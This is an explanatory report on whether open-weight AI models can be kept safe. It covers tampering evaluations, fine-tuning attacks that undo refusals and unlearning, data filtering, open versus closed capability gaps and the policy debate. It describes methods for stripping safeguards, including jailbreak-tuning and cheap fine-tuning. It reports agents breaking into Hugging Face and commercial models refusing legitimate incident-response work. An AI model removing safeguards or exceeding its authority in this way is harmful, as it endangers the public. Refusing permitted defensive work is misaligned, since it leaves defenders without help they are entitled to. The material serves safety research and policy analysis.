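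The biggest problem is that a worst-case test is done at one point in time, but people can keep modifying the weights indefinitely. The study found the most that one team could get out of the model in the summer of 2025. Like any capability result, this is normally a minimum. Wallace and colleagues say the result might have been higher with more and better data, software that divides a long task among several agents, specialised security tools, or a combination of gpt-oss and other models. Their cyber training data, for instance, contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws.

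The study is still much better evidence than a record of refusals, because a well-funded team with excellent methods tried hard to make the model dangerous and got only modest improvements, particularly in cybersecurity. It supports the claim that gpt-oss wasn't an emergency when OpenAI released it, but it can't give a permanent upper limit on what people will do with the model.

### Tampering as a test for closed models

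Worst-case testing can be useful even for a closed model, whose weights outsiders can't change. Che and colleagues found that tampering with a model can help evaluators estimate how well it will withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could be misused. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal values. In a separate experiment, they ran the same range of attacks on nine versions of Llama, eight trained to refuse harmful requests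 and one trained to comply.

The two kinds of attack had very different effects on one of the unlearned models. The original Llama answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After unlearning with the method that scored highest on a combined measure of removing the knowledge and keeping other abilities, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The most successful prompt attack raised this to only 28%, so an evaluator who tried only prompt attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most successful tampering attack raised it to 66%.

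Che and colleagues then checked whether tampering results could predict how well the prompt attacks would work. Nobody had trained the models to resist these prompt attacks, so the researchers treated them as stand-ins for future ones.

- Mild forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or removing some of the weights, tended to work best on the same models on which prompt attacks worked best. An evaluator could use them to judge which of several models is likely to be more vulnerable.
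- Fine-tuning on relevant biology usually recovered at least as much as any prompt did. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. An evaluator could use this as a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts might achieve.

A harder test used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the researchers linked to the institute knew how it worked, so the others couldn't have adjusted their methods to it. The first pattern was weaker here, but fine-tuning still matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, a developer who had treated the fine-tuning result as the most an attack could achieve would have been wrong.

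Adding tampering results also modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 when all four used prompts to 0.83 when some used tampering.

The results for the nine safety-tuned models were less conclusive. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompts, but Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that the success of one reliably predicted the success of the other, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering results did correlate well with results from a separate multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs.

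Suppose a developer plans to offer a closed model that refuses to help with some dangerous task, and testers can't get it to help with any of thousands of prompts. If a little fine-tuning then makes the model good at the task, the ability was probably there all along, and safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt, or on the filters and monitoring around the model. If extensive fine-tuning can't produce the ability, a clever prompt is much less likely to produce it. The developer also learns what would happen if someone stole the weights or misused a hosted fine-tuning service.

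Che and colleagues compare this with the way engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load. In their experiments, tampering also needed less computation than the leading automated methods of searching for prompts. Outside evaluators need at least grey-box access to tamper with a model, which is another reason for developers to grant that access.

A tampering test will sometimes be too pessimistic. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring back what it already knew, and an attacker who has only prompts may be unable to do either. A developer who rejected every closed model that failed such a test would probably reject nearly all of them. The figure of 60 out of 65 also may not hold for a frontier model, because all the models were versions of one 8-billion-weight Llama. Many of the 65 were successive stages of the same training run, so they provide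 much less independent evidence than 65 separate models would.

### What Thinking Machines disclosed about Inkling

In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study based on the same idea as OpenAI's. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

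Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons-related fields and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

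The announcement gives these conclusions without the scores behind them, the names of the comparison models, or the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning. It describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did in the second half of its study. Readers can't tell whether the testers found little because they didn't try very hard. OpenAI's study also has gaps, but it includes enough detail for outsiders to find and debate them.

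Still, Thinking Machines doesn't base its case on refusals, which it says can't count as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight release. It also accepts that matching existing models on dangerous tasks isn't enough, and says it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use.

### Small additions to a growing risk

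Both companies based their decisions partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If ten equally capable models are available for download, publishing an eleventh may help attackers very little. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene once the weights were out.

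To estimate marginal risk, a developer has to test the existing alternatives as well as its own model. Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. They also recommend that a developer repeat the affected tests whenever it materially changes the training data, the model's tools or how the model is released.

Comparing test scores leaves out how easy each model is to run. Two models might do equally well on every biology test while one needs a roomful of computers and the other runs on a single chip. Publishing the second would put the ability within reach of many more people. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end chip, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only evaluation scores, and not factors such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune.

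A more basic difficulty is that small increases add up. Suppose an open-weight model would be too dangerous if it scored 60 on some test of biological ability, and the best one available scores 40. Each developer will release a model only if it scores at most 3 points above the best one available. If every release adds the full 3 points, the seventh scores 61. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together they have made available a model that none of them would have released in one step.

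This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio had compared the modified model with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found it somewhat better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, and the apparent marginal risk of gpt-oss fell, although it was no less capable than before. A developer whose model looks too risky to release may therefore only have to wait until a less cautious competitor releases a comparable one.

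When a comparable model is already public, refusing to publish another won't take the first one back, and society loses whatever benefits the second would have brought. This is often a good argument for a single release, but it fails as a rule for all developers because it gives no point at which they should stop publishing models.

A developer with an absolute limit, such as refusing to publish any model that scores 60 or more, would have held back the seventh model in the example, however small the step. Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any single large jump. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. The right limit also depends on how well society can cope. A score of 60 might be tolerable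 only once DNA suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences.

A limit of this kind works only if developers roughly agree on where it is and can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds don't help developers agree, and detecting when a model reaches the limit requires a good worst-case test for each new model. The developers of gpt-oss and Inkling could report that removing the safeguards didn't reveal a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues doubt this will last, because they think even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They think safe releases will then probably need new protections, including ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

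## Can safeguards survive modification of the weights?

If a safeguard could survive fine-tuning, a developer could publish a model's weights and still limit what people did with them. This would weaken the case for keeping models closed, and tests of the original weights would be better evidence about how modified copies behave. But Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any protection, so developers can only hope to make tampering difficult.

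Developers can try to make safeguards survive changes to the weights in two main ways. They can train a finished model further so that it resists tampering or loses its dangerous knowledge, or they can remove dangerous material from the data before training so that the model never learns it.

### Why refusals are shallow

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that calls such a change a "wrapper" around the model's existing capabilities. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes much less training than teaching the model a new subject. This also helps explain why customers can weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data.

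Unlearning is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. A typical method trains the model on dangerous text until its internal values for that text look like random noise, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. But Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether protected models had really lost forbidden knowledge by fine-tuning them on unrelated data. That data couldn't teach the models the missing facts, so if the ability returned, the models must have had the knowledge all along. Much of the ability returned under both defences they studied, in one case after training on only 100 harmless examples.

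If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for intervening during pre-training, because a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

### Two defences that looked durable

Qi and colleagues studied two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

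Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed to resist. Even so, small changes to the tests gave very different results:

- The original tests of RepNoise used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run came out the same. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst run in several cases left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.
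- TAR's developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed and a third partly worked. Over five runs of each, the best result was above 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, close to the score of the original model.
- Attacks worked more consistently with a widely used training program than with the programs the defences' developers had written. Minor changes to the training settings also made an unreliable attack reliable.
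- An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test, which is what guessing would give. It scored over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format.
- TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the average result. For biology, 20 of the 28 were the same method on the same data with different settings.

The average attack success rate is a poor guide to how well a safeguard works because attackers can choose the attacks that succeed and repeat them. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a researcher who runs it once will probably conclude that the defence held.

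A later version of TAR no longer failed when the question format changed, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are worthless, but they want developers to specify what a safeguard can withstand, as ratings for safes do. One such rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools can't get in within 15 minutes.

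Other defences have the same problem. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### Testing defences on the same terms

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests for comparing defences directly. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers.

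Of the nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data to represent accidental damage, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal values while it was running. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They also required the tampered model to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because some attacks made a model compliant but too incompetent to be much help.

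For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning did the most damage, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with the techniques of jailbreak prompts, was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. Altering the internal values had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores.

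Among the five protected models, only TAR clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12. But even before any attack, TAR scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model, partly because TAR often ignored the required answer format.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. The table shows what happened under the malicious attacks.

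| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose general knowledge scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

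Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Such defences may therefore be somewhat useful on a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider screens the data and decides how long training lasts, but anyone who downloads the weights can train for longer.

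These scores show how willing a model is to help with something harmful more than how useful its help would be, because a convincing answer can still be wrong. Larger models don't seem to be safer, since in preliminary tests those with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models in the same families. TamperBench can also test models whose developers filtered the training data, but Hossain and colleagues studied only refusals.

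### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the main test of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some models they first filtered out material related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for key terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents containing at least two of these terms went on to a classifier, which checked whether they were really about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so the slower classifier had to process only the rest, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

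A stronger but cruder version of the filter left out the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, including plenty of harmless biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

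O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

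The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and in some cases the models scored higher on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology, which helped them guess.

### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such run at about $50 of computing time. They also describe 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount that the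 models resisted. On either reading, computing costs alone would deter hardly anyone.

The data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a set of questions and documents that, together with related sets for other kinds of weapon, cost over $200,000 to make, and those sets were designed to be fairly harmless. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to assemble good training material. This would rule out most ordinary users and many skilled developers, but a professional team could afford it. If that team published the data or the retrained model, others would not have to pay for the work again.

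Maiwald and colleagues tested how much protection data filtering gives when the missing data are easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins rather than from ordinary text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins but about as well on others, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. For specialised models of this kind, filtering gives very little protection against someone who has the sequences.

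### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the summary of a particular scientific paper. When they put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Giving a model a search tool could have the same effect.

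Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied passage and more resistant to some other attacks, so the two methods work better together than separately. However, no defended model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find information with a search tool, its user can too, so the model adds less. That seems right for a single fact, but a hard project also requires knowing what to look for and which sources to trust. Human experts search better than novices, and a model that knows the subject may likewise search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this directly in large models, so we can't say how much of filtering's benefit remains once a model has web access.

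This weakness could be useful for a closed model. A provider could filter sensitive biology out of the model, then connect it to a database of that material only for vetted researchers.

### Filtering words and training against a subject

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes good text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless pages, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest model trained on token-filtered text predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect of filtering increased with model size, which is encouraging because the models that developers worry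 about are far larger.

Rathi and Radford found that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which suggests that a model does not have to know about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, then occasionally trained the model in reverse on some of them to make it worse at predicting medical text. They did this during pre-training, which Casper and colleagues had suggested might make defences last longer. With about 1 billion weights, a suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a filtered one to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At a ninth of that size, it needed only 3 times as much.

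But the 20-fold increase was from about 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, or about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training. This figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* to judge which method is weaker, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well much smaller models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether models could answer questions about biological threats. The result shows that suppression can add to filtering, but not that it would stop someone with a good dataset.

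### What remains unsolved, and the case of cyber

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern these defences. Developers don't know how to filter training data well across many languages, or whether a model can learn a dangerous ability by combining harmless documents. Researchers have mostly tested resistance to fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or cut out some of the weights. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure resistance in training steps, tokens, money or effort. No tamper-resistant defence stops a model from using harmful information that someone supplies to it.

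It is also unclear which harms filtering can prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. A tendency such as being offensive doesn't depend on particular facts, and models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to provoke. Even for knowledge, the result depends on how the filtering is done, since halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss seems to have made little difference.

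Cyber capability is harder to filter out than biology, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data could limit it. The knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. For example, programmers can learn what to fix from a bug report that explains how an attacker could take over a program. A filter based on a list of hacking terms would flag a lot of ordinary technical writing, and a model trained without that writing might produce less secure code.

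Even in the medical experiments, filtering also affected related subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine without suppressing it, their largest model also got worse at biology questions, by about a third as much as at medical ones. Programming and hacking probably overlap more than biology and medicine do.

Some of the ability is also general skill rather than knowledge about security, as gpt-oss's failures at hacking exercises showed. Developers want a coding agent to manage its time, use its tools well and keep trying, and filtering out security text would not remove those skills. An attacker could supply a missing fact about a particular weakness in the prompt.

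Developers can also try to remove only the offensive knowledge from a finished model by training it further. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that one such method greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on its general computing knowledge. But RepNoise and TAR also seemed to work until other people fine-tuned the models they were meant to protect, so a low score straight after training is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. For now, a developer who wants to publish a strong coding model has to assume that attackers will be able to use all its abilities, and decide on that basis whether to release it.

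## Is restriction worth its cost when capable open models exist?

Developers can't yet publish a model with lasting safeguards, so they may decide to keep the weights closed. But this disadvantages customers, researchers and countries, and critics doubt that it achieves much once people can download a model nearly as good. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends largely on how far ahead the closed model is at the task people fear, and on how defenders use that lead.

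### How far behind the open models are

Suppose a developer restricts a model because it is good at finding faults in software. If an attacker can download an equally good one, the restriction inconveniences honest customers and hardly affects the attacker. Developers reason the same way when they judge a release by its marginal risk. This argument assumes the two models are equally good, so the size of any gap between them matters.

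Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had already been available for five months, scored 153.5. The index is imprecise enough that the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

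The best evidence on cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on cyber ranges. One range imitates a company network of about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

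The table shows which closed models the open ones matched. The last two rows are overall assessments by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported in The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
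| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, cyber range | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not stated | About 8 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it considers the ranges weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The two institutes give different lags for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6,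 which were released about four months apart. CAISI's six months presumably runs to its assessment in July.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it is a weaker model.

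However, none of this shows that the newest closed models have an open equivalent. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match them. A model can also look like a substitute until someone tests the relevant skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't block any of the offensive work.

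The lag between open and closed models exists partly because leading developers keep their best weights closed. If one of them published its best model, the lag would fall to almost nothing that day. So a short lag may justify a developer in publishing a model that is already behind, but not the most capable one.

### What a few months can buy

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose a closed model can find 500 serious flaws in a company's software, the company's engineers can fix 30 a week, and an equally capable open model will appear in four months. If the engineers start at once, they will finish in about 17 weeks, just before the open model appears. If they have to wait three months for access to the closed model, they will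 have fixed only about 130 flaws when the open model appears.

The delay doesn't help if defenders can't or don't use the closed model, and it helps little with equipment that nobody can update. Sometimes four months is also far too short. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. If the defence takes three years, a four-month lead covers a ninth of that time.

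If a developer's model is worse than the best open one, restricting access to it does not delay misuse. The developer can still monitor its customers and ban those who misuse the model, but a banned customer can download a better one.

### Is hosted fine-tuning the same weakness?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights doesn't solve the main problem it is meant to address, which is that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Any model that customers can fine-tune may therefore have the same weakness, even if its weights are never published. Gomes thinks European regulation also fails to address it, because someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant,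 and removing safeguards takes very little computing power.

The same kind of training can weaken both hosted models and models with downloadable weights. But a provider whose checks miss an attack can still monitor the tuned model and withdraw it, while nobody can do this to a downloaded copy. The shared weakness is therefore a good reason to add restrictions on hosted fine-tuning rather than drop those on weights.

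Gomes's second argument is that restriction moves the risk elsewhere. If people can't get a capable model through supervised channels, they may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, where their activity is harder to see. This is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Neither example shows that closed weights drive attackers to less supervised models.

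His own proposal is to supervise the chips by building a tamper-proof module into new ones. The module would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered copies, and require regular check-ins. If this worked, it could provide some oversight of people who run open models on their own machines, which developers can't do now. But existing chips will stay in use for years. The proposal may also have the same fault that Gomes finds in European regulation, because it would record only training runs above some threshold of computing power. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards takes so little computing power that it would probably go unrecorded.

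### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

Restrictions can also hinder people trying to stop an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done from records of more than 17,000 actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it says let it do in hours what would usually take days.

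The safeguards caused the trouble, and a provider can relax those for approved customers without publishing any weights. But a company under attack can't wait for approval. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the affected credentials inside Hugging Face, which an outside service can't do in the same way. SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and vetted before an incident.

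GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough for the investigation. So the case shows that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but not that the most capable model needs to be open. An investigation may be easier than some other defensive work. A company that wants to find a new flaw before an attacker does may need a model as good as the attacker's.

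Restricting access also hinders researchers. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. Many of these studies can use older or smaller open models, but a researcher who wants to know how the newest closed model works needs the developer's permission.

### The industry letter

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, also bases part of its case on defenders' needs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to the arrival of Kimi K3, which came close to American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government had been considering measures including sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation.

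The signatories argue that open weights let businesses choose a cheap model for simple work, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. An open model lets many more people look for faults and develop safeguards. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

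Much of the safety argument for open models rests on a comparison with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. But programmers who find a fault in shared code can usually see which lines cause it, and careful users install the correction. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and an attacker who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

The letter's argument about single points of failure is stronger. When Anthropic switched off two models in June after a government order, all customers using them lost access at once. A company that could fall back on an open model would have been less vulnerable.

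### Altered models are easy to get

Wide access also helps people who want a model without safeguards. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of open models (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. One of them, based on Google's Gemma 3, wrote code for stealing credit card details.

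The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the previous year, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, one person may account for many downloads, and some users probably just want fewer refusals of harmless requests. The published results show that the models would answer, but they don't show that the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

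Even so, the tests suggest that removing safeguards no longer requires much skill. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that doing so might once have taken a better-informed and more persistent person, but that it is now much easier for an average person. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release versions that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. In both replies, the case for release depends on testing what the model can do.

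### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people had accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business, which depends on selling access to closed ones. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

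He supports three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and making safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejects the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that testing should settle the question.

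The letter also calls for rigorous evaluation, so the two sides disagree less than the public argument suggests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that demonstrated safety should determine how openly a developer releases each model. The difficult case is an open model that fails the test. A mandatory test has little point unless it can stop or delay publication, but the letter's signatories warn against "premature restrictions". Testing also can't settle whether attackers or defenders will make better use of a model, because it measures only what the model can do. As Amodei concedes, the tests would have to be global. If only American developers had to pass them, a dangerous model could still come from another country.

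### What governments can still restrict

Neither governments nor developers can recall published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in September by the legal site Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Recent events suggest that governments can still intervene at three points: hosted services, unpublished weights, and computing power.

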